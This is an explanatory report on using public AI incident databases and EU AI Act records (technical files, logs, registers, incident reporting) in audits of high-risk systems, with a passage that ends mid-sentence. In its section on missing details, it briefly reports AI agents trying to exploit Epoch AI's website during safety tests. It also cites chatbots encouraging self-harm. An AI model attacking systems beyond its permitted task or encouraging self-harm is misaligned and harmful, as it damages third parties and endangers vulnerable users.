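# Using AI risk knowledge bases in audits and regulatory investigations of high-risk systems

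## Risk knowledge bases, audits and investigations

An AI risk knowledge base is a structured, searchable collection of records on the harms, incidents and risks of AI systems, and of documents that describe how developers dealt with those risks. An auditor examining software that ranks job applicants could use it to find out whether software of this kind has failed before, whom it harmed, and why. A good answer would identify the earlier tools, the applicants who lost out, and a cause that the auditor can look for in the present software, such as training data that reproduces a company's old hiring habits.

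Such an answer draws on records of past events, catalogues of possible risks, and documents about particular systems. These three kinds of source differ in who writes them and what they can be used to prove.

Records of past events cover incidents and hazards. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction led to harm; a hazard is an event that could plausibly have done so. In Rotterdam, for example, software for detecting welfare fraud frequently labelled immigrants as fraudsters, as Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues recount in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (2024). The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, has a narrower legal category, the "serious incident". The law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces the current text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under it, an incident or malfunction is serious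 if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Software that ranks applicants would most likely enter this category through fundamental rights, by discriminating unlawfully.

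Catalogues of possible risks list ways AI systems could cause harm, so they can alert an auditor to a failure that nobody has reported yet, but they cannot show how much that failure matters in a given system. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and both depend on where and how people use the system.

Documents about particular systems come mostly from the companies that build them. The main one in EU law is the technical documentation, which the developer of a high-risk system must keep. Annex IV of the Act sets its minimum contents, which include the system's purpose and version, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, the origin of the training data, signed and dated test reports, a description of how the developer manages risk, and a record of later changes. The documentation also contains the plan for post-market monitoring,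 in which the developer keeps collecting data on how the system performs in use.

A knowledge base is useful largely because it links these records. Suppose an incident record shows that an earlier ranking tool placed women lower than equally qualified men. That record alone would give an auditor reason to suspect a new tool of the same bias, but no way to check. A catalogue might list several mechanisms that produce this result, such as using career gaps as a signal. The auditor could then look in the new tool's technical file to see whether its developer tested for that mechanism and what the test found.

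EU law already gives past harm some weight. Article 9 of the Act requires developers of high-risk systems to identify "known" and reasonably foreseeable risks, and a risk is hard to call unknown once a searchable public record describes it. Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to the high-risk list. When it does so, it must consider how far those uses have already caused harm, and the evidence can include reports and documented allegations submitted to national authorities.

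### High-risk systems and the bodies responsible for them

The Act imposes its strictest duties on high-risk systems, and a system can be classified as high-risk under either of two annexes. In May 2026 the Commission explained both routes in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which also give examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not.

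An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of the EU laws listed there, or a safety component of such a product, and if the product must undergo assessment by an outside body before sale. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. In July 2026 the EU narrowed the definition of a safety component through the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). A function that only makes a surgical robot more convenient to operate now falls outside the definition, unless its failure could endanger health and safety. Under the Omnibus, the Act's requirements also no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation.

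Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. A developer can argue that a listed tool poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. That argument fails if the tool profiles people, as software for ranking candidates usually does. A developer who relies on this exception must document its reasoning and register the system, so limited records exist even for systems outside the high-risk regime.

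Five kinds of organisation matter in what follows.

- **The provider** develops the system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name.
- **The deployer** uses the system under its own authority: the employer that ranks applicants, or the hospital that operates the robot.
- **A notified body** is an independent assessor that a national authority has officially designated to check products before sale.
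- **A market surveillance authority** is the public authority that checks products once they are on the market. For a surgical robot this is normally the existing medical-device authority, and for a bank's credit-scoring system it is normally the financial supervisor.
- **The AI Office** is the European Commission service that supervises general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and some of the systems that companies build on them.

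The division of work between the AI Office and national authorities depends on who developed the model and the system that runs on it. If one company or corporate group develops both a general-purpose model and an applicant-ranking tool that runs on it, the AI Office alone supervises that company's compliance, while the employer that buys the tool remains under its national authority. An investigation into one biased hiring round could therefore involve two supervisors, each with part of the evidence. Products under Annex I, such as the surgical robot, are an exception and stay with national authorities whichever model they contain. The AI Office also supervises AI systems within the largest online platforms and search engines.

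### Assessments, audits and investigations

*Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021) defines auditing broadly, as a structured process for assessing whether an entity's past or present behaviour is consistent with relevant principles, regulations or norms. By this definition, much of the AI Act is about auditing, although the word appears mainly in the annexes. A person who consults a knowledge base may be taking part in any of several procedures, which differ in who carries them out, when, and how much of the system's inner workings they can examine.

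| Procedure | Who carries it out | When | Access to the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity assessment by internal control | The provider | Before sale or first use, and again after a substantial modification | Everything the provider holds |
| Conformity assessment with a notified body | A notified body, on the provider's application | At the same points, with periodic audits afterwards | Technical documentation; data sets where relevant; the trained model as a last resort |
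| Internal audit | The developer's own staff | At any time | Whatever the organisation allows them |
| Independent audit | Researchers, journalists or civil society groups | Usually after deployment | Often only the system's outputs |
| Regulatory investigation | A market surveillance authority or the AI Office | Usually once the system is on the market | Documentation and data sets; source code under strict conditions |

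A conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the provider carries it out alone for every area of Annex III except biometrics, so no outsider has to see the result before the applicant-ranking tool goes on sale. The tool's maker verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, checks its technical documentation against the legal requirements, and verifies that its design process and its monitoring of the system in use match that documentation.

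Mökander and colleagues generally welcomed the Commission's original proposal but singled out these internal checks as needing stronger institutional safeguards. Their concern still applies to the current Act, which keeps self-assessment for seven of the eight areas. The Commission can extend assessment by notified bodies to these areas through a delegated act, without a new law. It must first consider how well internal control has prevented or reduced harm, and whether notified bodies have the capacity for the work. Records of incidents involving self-assessed systems would be direct evidence of how well internal control has worked, provided that each record identifies the system and the assessment procedure it went through.

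A notified body sees much more than an outsider does. It examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and it can obtain full access to the training, validation and testing data where it needs them. It may ask the provider for further evidence or tests, and it must run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. It can access the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means have failed. After approving the quality management system, it carries out periodic audits. It must also tell other notified bodies about certificates it has refused, withdrawn or suspended, which is a limited way of sharing bad results because only other assessors receive them.

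Providers of biometric systems may choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards (European technical standards that carry a legal presumption of compliance) or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise they need a notified body. Where police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. The surgical robot goes through the procedure in medical-device law, with the AI Act's requirements added.

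Internal auditors can in principle get better access than independent ones, including to the code, the test logs and the complaints file, but they work for the organisation they are auditing. Hartmann and colleagues call outside auditors hired by the developer "second-party" auditors, who are somewhat more independent but may be tempted to please a client. They reserve "third-party" for organisations that have no contract with the developer, including regulators. EU product law uses the term more loosely and treats a notified body's work as third-party assessment, even though the provider usually chooses the body and applies to it. From here on, "independent audit" means an audit by researchers, journalists or civil society groups who have no such tie to the developer.

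These independent auditors have the weakest access. They usually work after deployment, querying a system and studying its outputs or relying on documents its operator agrees to release. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives vetted researchers a route to data from the largest platforms, while the AI Act gives researchers and civil society no comparable right for high-risk systems. They argue for closing this gap. Without such a right, public incident records matter more to independent auditors than to anyone else in the table, because a journalist, unlike a regulator, cannot demand the technical file.

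A conformity assessment checks whether a system meets the requirements before it reaches users, whereas a regulatory investigation often begins with a suspected breach and works backwards to its cause. Market surveillance authorities can obtain the provider's full documentation and data sets where they need them. They can see source code only if it is necessary for assessing conformity and if tests based on the data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient. A knowledge base can help an investigator decide which documents to request, but it cannot replace them, because a report about a similar product does not establish what went wrong in the one under investigation.

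### When the duties apply

Most uses of a risk knowledge base under the AI Act's high-risk rules are still in the future. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but the AI Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to **2 December 2027** for Annex III systems and from August 2027 to **2 August 2028** for Annex I systems. As of December 2026, the makers of the applicant-ranking tool and the surgical robot do not yet have to put them through an assessment against the AI Act, although the robot must already satisfy medical-device law.

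Lawmakers said the main reasons for the delay were that the technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise the rules were both late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development. Without them, a provider has to work out largely for itself what counts as adequate testing or risk management, and an assessor has less to judge the provider's answer against.

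Other parts of the Act already apply. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models, prohibited practices, transparency and AI literacy began in August 2026. An authority could therefore search incident records today while investigating a banned use of AI. But there is not yet a body of high-risk assessments under the Act, so no one can use them to measure whether such searches improve the results. For now, the evidence has to come from voluntary incident databases and older reporting systems for products such as cars and medical devices.

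Many systems will still lack the new files after 2027. If a provider lawfully places one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but there is no such deadline for systems used by private employers. A company could buy an applicant-ranking tool that first went on sale in November 2027 and use it for years, and the provider would never have to compile a technical file for it under the Act.

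## Public databases of AI incidents and risks

Anyone can search the main public collections of AI harms and risks without asking the companies concerned. The AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's incident monitor record events, mostly ones reported in the news. The AI Vulnerability Database records weaknesses in AI systems, and the MIT AI Risk Repository lists risks described in earlier publications.

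### The main collections

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database (AIID) in late 2018, and a small non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it. Each entry is an incident, an event in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Each incident has a number, and the editors attach the reports they accept about it. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) gives two reasons for grouping several reports under one number. Accounts of an incident often disagree, and more reports supply more of the words that a later user might search for.

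Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database (AIID), even anonymously, and human editors decide whether it describes a distinct event that fits the definition of an incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they find by chance, though some set up keyword alerts. The editors do not establish whether an allegation is true. The AIID explained in 2022 that whether it classifies something as an incident or an "issue", its term for a harm that has yet to occur or come to light, usually depends on what someone alleges. An auditor should therefore treat an entry as a lead, not as a finding against the company.

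The AIAAIC repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) has a wider scope. Charlie Pownall founded it in June 2019 and manages it with a group of contributors. *When Artificial Intelligence Fails* (Rodrigues, Resseguier and Santiago, 2023), which draws on interviews with the people behind several databases, reports that an AIAAIC entry could be an incident, a public concern with no proven harm, an AI system or a flawed data set. Contributors detected, assessed, classified and summarised each case, and the managing editor approved it before publication. A case needed coverage in a trusted mainstream outlet such as Reuters or the *Financial Times*; coverage in the technical press alone was not enough. The repository's fields include country, sector, developer, operator, technology, purpose, risks and harms. A later extension sorts the harms into nine categories and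 69 subcategories, according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026).

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, in which software does almost all the work. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the steps:

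1. Event Registry, a news platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into an "event". The monitor retrieves the events that concern AI.
2. A small language model discards events that look unrelated to harm, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents or hazards.
3. The models then label the individual articles, and the event takes whichever label is most common among them.
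4. Another model writes a title and summary and fills in fields such as country, severity and type of harm. It works from three articles, chosen by the ranking of the outlets that published them.
5. Software looks for existing entries with similar summaries, and a model decides whether they describe the same event.

The OECD does not independently verify the articles behind the entries in its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A model fills in each entry's fields when the entry first appears, so they cannot reflect what an investigator finds months later. Each entry includes a machine-written reason for its label, which lets a reader see how low the threshold for that label can be. On 2 December 2026, the Monitor listed a set of Elon Musk interviews as a hazard because he warned in them that AI might cause human extinction. The entry gave the type of harm as physical (death).

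The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), maintained by the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, was inspired by CVE, the catalogue that gives known software flaws a standard identifier. AVID records weaknesses, whether or not they have hurt anyone. Its taxonomy sorts them by stage of development and by whether they affect security, ethics or performance. The CVE model suits some AI problems better than others. Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026), in *Matching Incidents to Use Cases*, point out that a security flaw exists in the code even while the software is idle, whereas a hiring model that reproduces biased historical data is doing what its developers trained it to do. The model causes harm only when an employer uses it to choose between people.

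Each entry in the MIT AI Risk Repository is a risk that researchers at MIT FutureTech extracted from an existing framework or taxonomy. The repository's causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system is responsible, whether the act is intentional, and whether it happens before or after deployment. Its domain taxonomy sorts risks by subject and had seven domains and 23 subdomains when Mylius (2025) described it in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*.

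The collections count different things, so their sizes are not directly comparable. Golpayegani and colleagues describe AVID's taxonomy but give no figure for the database's size.

| Collection | What the figure counts | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Incident numbers, per the AI Incident Database | Up to 1828 in mid-November 2026 |
| AIAAIC | Incidents covered by the media, per Golpayegani and colleagues | More than 2,200 in October 2026 |
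| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards together, per the OECD | About 19,660 on 5 December 2026 |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Risks taken from 74 frameworks, per Golpayegani and colleagues | 1,725 in 2026 |

The OECD monitor's total is more than ten times the AIID's, although the two probably draw on much the same news. The monitor grew by about 95 entries between 2 and 5 December. The AIID, where people review each submission, added 148 from May through July.

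### From a report to a classified entry

A small accident in Japan shows what happens to a report on its way into a database. On 9 November 2026, the first day of a trial service in Toyooka, an autonomous bus with six passengers hit a stone wall, but nobody was hurt. The city published a notice that gave the time and place and explained that the bus had detected a large oncoming vehicle and swerved left to avoid it. The city did not know the cause and suspended the service while it investigated.

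The AIID's editors recorded this as Incident 1825, under a title stating that an Autonomous a2z ROii bus struck a roadside wall during a passenger trial. They added the make of the bus, which the notice did not give, and a permanent incident number to which they can attach later reports. The title leaves out the oncoming vehicle, the absence of injuries and the fact that the cause was unknown. These details are in the notice, which readers can find by opening the entry, but anyone who only counts or filters entries will miss them. Neither the notice nor the title gives the version of the driving software, which an investigator would need to tell whether other buses have the same problem.

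The next step is classification. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains that two taxonomies on the AIID's platform direct annotators to different parts of the same event.

The first is the harm framework of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which concerns outcomes. Annotators separate tangible harm, meaning observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, such as a violation of rights. They also distinguish harm that occurred from near misses and from harm that might occur later. For the Toyooka bus, an annotator would record the place, date and parties involved, then decide whether there was tangible harm. The notice mentions a collision but no damage, so one annotator might reasonably classify it as a harm event and another as a near miss.

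The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy covers the causes of incidents. Annotators record what the system was for, what technology it used and what technical failure led to the harm. They mark each answer as known or potential, quote the passage they relied on and explain their reasoning. The bus's goal is easy to identify, but an annotator who suspected that the software misjudged the space beside the road could record this only as a potential cause until the city published its findings.

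CSET annotations are more useful to an auditor for finding out who might be hurt, and GMF annotations for deciding what to test. Neither covers most of the database. In 2024, annotators had applied the CSET framework to 214 of the AIID's more than 750 incidents and GMF to 188. Kornilova and colleagues, two of whom work on the AIID, describe annotating system goals under GMF as "time consuming and speculative". GMF is also of little use when the technology worked as intended and a person misused it. Such cases are common. Of the 148 incidents that the AIID added from May to July 2026, its editors grouped 27 under scams and impersonation and 25 under political and civic influence operations.

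Automation can extend classification to every entry, with some loss of accuracy. Mylius built a tool in which a language model assigns each AIID incident to the MIT risk categories and to one of the AI Act's risk levels. The model separately rates the severity of harm in ten categories based on CSET's. Auditors can filter for incidents labeled high-risk, but the labels are generated from news reports and are not legal classifications. In spot checks, about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, and a few differed by much more. These differences were more common for qualitative harms than for quantified ones, so the ratings are less dependable for discrimination than for financial loss.

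Human annotators also disagree. Paeth and colleagues found that CSET's repeated revisions of its definitions and examples reduced the variation between annotators but did not remove it, partly because people bring different cultural experience to questions of intangible harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) pooled 1,331 incidents involving children, drawn from the AIID, AIAAIC and OECD collections, and its coders classified how each system had failed. Their agreement was 0.67 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, which is below the conventional threshold for firm conclusions. A finding such as "most failures of this kind come from poor filtering" could change with different coders, so an auditor who relies on such a finding should check it against the underlying reports.

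### Which harms go missing

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass to reach a public database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and pass the record to someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition of an incident. If each filter let through half of the cases that reached it, fewer than 2% of all cases would enter the database.

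Sudden and dramatic harms to articulate English speakers reach incident databases most easily, such as a fatal crash or a shocking chatbot reply that spreads on social media. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a harm that would probably go unrecorded, in which a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people from certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model. This is a serious weakness for audits under the AI Act, because many of the uses listed in Annex III harm people in similarly hidden ways. Applicants rejected by a ranking tool rarely see how it scored the others, and may not know that it exists.

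*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists only five of the 148 new incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) under economic, employment, pricing and profiling harms. One of them, Incident 1575, concerns an allegation that Eightfold AI's tools secretly scored job applicants for employers.

Coverage also varies widely by country and company. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that 46.9% of the AIAAIC incidents it examined took place in the United States, compared with 6.5% in the United Kingdom and 5.9% in China. In the AIID, Tesla and Facebook were each the deployer in about 6% of incidents, while the deployer was unknown in 4%. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares incidents with company disclosures, warns that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* adds that harms which build up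 slowly, such as emotional dependency, seldom produce an event to report.

An editor's research interests can affect which incidents a database records. Reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo led Atherton, the AIID's lead editor, to search local coverage and work backwards. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents came from Kosovo, a country with fewer than two million people. He warns that such clusters partly reflect what the editors were researching. The search also added cases that international media had largely ignored, which suggests that many other countries would have more entries if someone searched for them.

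The databases include rights violations, but often under other names. When Rodrigues and colleagues examined the AIAAIC repository in 2022, its entries were labelled 361 times for privacy, 206 times for bias or discrimination, and 178 times for safety. They still considered the databases' coverage of human rights limited and asked the founders why. Some worried that a human rights framing would scare away the developers they most wanted to reach. Rodrigues and colleagues did not fully agree, and argued that the framing would make the records more useful to both human rights organisations and developers. An investigator looking for breaches of fundamental rights, one of the AI Act's categories of serious incident, has to search for "bias" or "privacy" and then work out which legal right was at stake.

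Even a case that reaches a database may lack the details an auditor most needs. In Incident 1828, AI agents tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, during another company's safety tests. Epoch did not name the models because it had not verified which ones were involved, so an auditor cannot tell whether the system under review contains one of them. Paeth and colleagues describe a similar problem with car accidents, where reports about the same vehicle model often lack the technical details needed to distinguish one failure from another.

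Outsiders also have to infer causes. Establishing that an AI system caused a harm requires showing that the harm would not have occurred without the system's behaviour, and newspapers rarely have the evidence to do this. Official reports from companies would help because companies have better access to the evidence, but Paeth and colleagues expect gaps even if reporting were mandatory. A company's logs may not cover the relevant period, or its customers may have modified the system.

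### The case for open and broad collection

The AIID's maintainers know most of these weaknesses but think a flawed public record is much better than none. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, compares AI with aviation, where systematically studying past accidents helped make flying safe. He argues that without a shared record, every product team starts from zero and repeats others' mistakes. He defends the database's breadth by arguing that AI is used in so many settings that nobody can list all its failures in advance, and a collection limited to known types of harm would miss new ones.

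The comparison with aviation supports collecting AI incidents, but it also shows what the AIID lacks. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) notes that aviation databases draw on extensive investigations by specialist teams. Most of the AIID's material comes from articles by journalists who never saw inside the system. McGregor hoped companies and governments would contribute their own records, but he concedes that they have not done so on the scale he wanted. Companies fear that a candid account of a harm will be used as evidence against them in court.

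Open databases are useful to auditors without legal powers because anyone can download the whole AIID, check how its editors classified a case and reclassify it for another purpose. The OECD's website limits each download to 100 results, so Mengesha and colleagues had to split their search into short periods and join the results. Openness also lets companies see allegations against them, but Rodrigues and colleagues found that none of the databases they studied had an explicit, detailed process for contesting an entry. AIAAIC came closest, with an email address for complaints and published decisions by its managing editor. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* recommends regular quality audits of the databases to check whether entries are correctly classified and meet the stated definition. Such audits would give regulators more reason to trust existing entries, though they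 would not fill the gaps in coverage.

### Why counts of entries do not measure risk

It is tempting to rank systems by the number of entries about them. But the number of harms in a database depends on at least three quantities, which Mengesha and colleagues separate. As a rough approximation:

> recorded harms = number of uses × harms per use × share of harms that reach the database

A riskier system can have fewer entries in an incident database because it is used less. Suppose employers use one ranking tool in 10,000 hiring rounds and it discriminates in 1% of them, while they use another in 500 rounds and it discriminates in 10%. If 2% of these cases reach a database, the first tool will have two entries and the second only one, even though the second is ten times as likely to discriminate in any given round. An auditor could correct for this with figures on how often each tool is used,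 but providers seldom publish them and none of the databases collects them systematically.

The amount of harm covered by a single AIID entry also varies widely. One entry covers the Toyooka bus incident, which injured nobody, and another covers a romance scam in Taiwan that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people. Incident 101 covers the entire Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children ended up in foster care. Paeth and colleagues note that editors could instead have treated each family's case as a separate incident, and that nobody can say exactly when the harm began or ended.

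Duplicates inflate the counts. The OECD monitor adds articles to an event for four days, so later coverage is likely to become a separate entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, among users in the United States. They found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about general trends, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

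Mengesha and colleagues then tried to estimate the underlying rate, using OpenAI's published figures on sensitive conversations and data on the number of chatbot users. They estimated that harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. Over the same period, conversations in which users sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to 33%. The calculation assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, which is a large assumption. Allowing for uncertainty, they gave a probability of only 58.6% to their conclusion that use had grown while harm per use had declined.

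They suggest comparing periods instead of relying on totals, because a constant bias will largely cancel out. However, the biases do not always stay constant. The OECD switched to language models for classification in November 2024 and has been reprocessing its older entries since, so a rise between 2024 and 2025 could partly reflect the new method. The Kosovo search had a similar effect on the AIID. Media interest also shifts. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted coverage into 14 themes and found that the share of attention was growing for some and declining for others.

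Incident counts are more useful as a minimum. If an auditor removes the duplicates and confirms that three separate ranking tools discriminated against women, the true number is at least three, and the provider of a fourth tool should have tested for such discrimination. But Kornilova and colleagues warn that finding no matching incident is not evidence that the risk is absent.

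## The records that EU law requires

Public incident databases often lack the software version, the test results and a reliable account of the cause. The AI Act requires companies and public bodies to keep records that should contain all three, but most of those records are confidential. An independent auditor can read little beyond a system's entry in the EU's public register.

### Files, logs and register entries

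The Act creates six main records for a high-risk system before anything has gone wrong.

| Record | Who makes it | Main contents | How long it must last | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management file (Article 9) | Provider | Risks, measures against them, test results, remaining risk | 10 years from the system's launch | Authorities; the notified body, if there is one |
| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | Provider | Design, data, tests, later changes | 10 years from launch | Authorities; the notified body, if there is one |
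| Logs (Articles 12 and 19) | The system, automatically | Events during use | Usually at least six months | Whoever controls them; authorities on a reasoned request |
| Register entry (Articles 49 and 71, Annex VIII) | Provider, and any public authority that deploys the system | Provider, purpose, status, instructions for use | No fixed period | Everyone, except for police, migration and border systems |
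| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Some deployers | Who could suffer harm, how, and what the deployer would do | No fixed period | Market surveillance authority; for public bodies, the register also has a summary |
| Post-market monitoring plan (Article 72) | Provider | How the provider will collect and analyse data on use | 10 years, as part of the technical documentation | Same as the technical documentation |

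Article 9, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, requires a provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify risks, estimate how serious they are in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, add any that its monitoring reveals, and adopt measures against them. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds that it defined beforehand. For instance, the maker of the applicant-ranking tool might decide that equally qualified men and women must reach the shortlist at rates no more than two percentage points apart. An auditor who finds this threshold in the file can check whether the tool met it and whether two points was a sensible choice, since the Act leaves the number to the provider.

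Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or the technical information it supplies. If an employer's hiring policy causes discrimination, and no change to the software or its instructions would help, the provider can leave that risk out of the file without breaching the Act.

The provider must draw up the technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date. For the surgical robot, a single file covers both the AI Act and medical-device law. Small and medium-sized companies may give the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept, and the AI Omnibus extended this option to somewhat larger companies. An investigator who compares a start-up's hiring tool with a large competitor's may therefore find much less detail in the start-up's file. The ten-year period runs from the day the system goes on the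 market, so employers may still be using a tool after the duty to keep its file has ended.

Logs can be deleted much sooner. Whoever controls them must keep them for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. If an employer rejects an applicant in January and she learns in September that software had ranked her, the employer may already have lawfully deleted the log that shows her score. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, Article 12 requires logs to record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the match. For other systems, it requires only that the logs can capture events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring use.

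The register, which the Act calls the EU database, covers every area of Annex III except critical infrastructure, which has national registers. Products under Annex I, such as the surgical robot, do not appear in it. Public authorities that deploy a listed system must add an entry, but private companies do not have to, so a journalist can learn from the register that a ranking tool exists but not which companies use it. The instructions for use, which the provider uploads with the entry, are probably the most informative part for an outsider. They must give the system's accuracy, any known or foreseeable circumstances in which it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups.

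The Omnibus shortened the register entries for Annex III systems that providers have judged not to be high-risk. The amending text in the Official Journal deletes the short summary of the provider's reasons and the list of Member States where the system is available. The entry still names the legal exception that the provider relies on, so a reader can learn that a company considers its CV-sorting tool to perform a narrow procedural task, but not why. Only an authority can request the full assessment. Lawmakers wanted registration to be more proportionate for systems that pose little risk, which makes sense when the provider has classified the system correctly. But the summary was also the easiest way for outsiders to notice a mistaken classification.

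Deployers must carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment, although most private employers are exempt. Article 27 applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council would have to assess the ranking tool before first using it, but a supermarket chain using the same tool would not. The assessment explains how and how often the deployer will use the system, which groups the system could affect, what harm it could do them, who will oversee it, and what will happen if the harm occurs.

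The Commission is consulting on a draft template for these assessments until 15 January 2027. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the final version will become an automated tool, and that deployers will have to use it and send the results to the market surveillance authority. If many deployers answer the same questions in the same order, an authority could compare how they judged the same product. The Omnibus makes this comparison slightly harder by letting deployers refer to sections of an existing data protection assessment instead of repeating them. When they do, the authority needs both documents.

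Post-market monitoring plans will be less uniform. The original Act told the Commission to adopt a binding template. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that providers can fit the plan to their organisation. Providers will have three months to use the template before the rules for Annex III systems apply. Two makers of ranking tools may measure discrimination in different ways and over different periods, which would make it hard for an authority to tell which tool performs worse.

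Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can also obtain the confidential records. Since the Omnibus, they ask the market surveillance authority for any documentation under the Act that they need for their work. That authority must get it from the provider or deployer if necessary and pass it on without undue delay, in machine-readable form.

### Reporting a serious incident

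The six records describe a system and its expected risks. The Act relies on providers to report actual harm, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the full procedure. Many of the article's terms are vague, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* of September 2025 is the best indication of how the Commission understands them. The Act required this guidance by 2 August 2025. Comments on the draft closed on 7 November 2025, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December 2026, so the interpretations below could still change.

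A provider first has to decide whether an event is a serious incident. The Act does not define "incident" on its own. The Commission's draft treats it as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs, such as a misclassification, a sharp drop in accuracy or temporary downtime. None of these is reportable unless it leads to one of the four kinds of harm in the legal definition, and the draft sets a threshold for each:

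- Harm to health is serious if, for example, it puts someone in hospital or lengthens an operation by a clinically relevant amount.
- Disruption of critical infrastructure must be irreversible as well as serious, such as the loss of an electricity substation that would take years to replace.
- Damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its purpose, and the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price.
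- Infringements of fundamental rights count only if they significantly interfere with those rights "on a large scale".

The last threshold matters most for hiring software, and it is the most doubtful. The Act requires "serious harm" for health, property and the environment, but for fundamental rights any infringement of the relevant obligations is enough. The Commission argues that, without a filter, authorities would receive many reports that require no action. But hundreds of small employers may use the same ranking tool, each unfairly rejecting only a few people. If providers judge each case separately, none will reach a large scale, and the authority will receive no reports that could reveal the pattern. The draft's examples of reportable infringements also include a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, with no minimum number of candidates.

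The provider must then look for a causal link between the malfunction and the harm. Under the Commission's draft, it is enough that the harm probably would not have occurred without the malfunction. The link can be indirect. If the tool discards qualified women and the employer interviews only the remaining applicants, the employer's decision does not break the causal link. Harm from a use that the provider could not reasonably have foreseen does not count. Unlike a journalist, the provider can test for the link by rerunning the same applications with only the gender changed and comparing the rankings.

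The provider does not have to wait for proof. It must report immediately once it has found a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and after a death, as soon as it suspects one. The outer limits run from the day it becomes aware of the incident:

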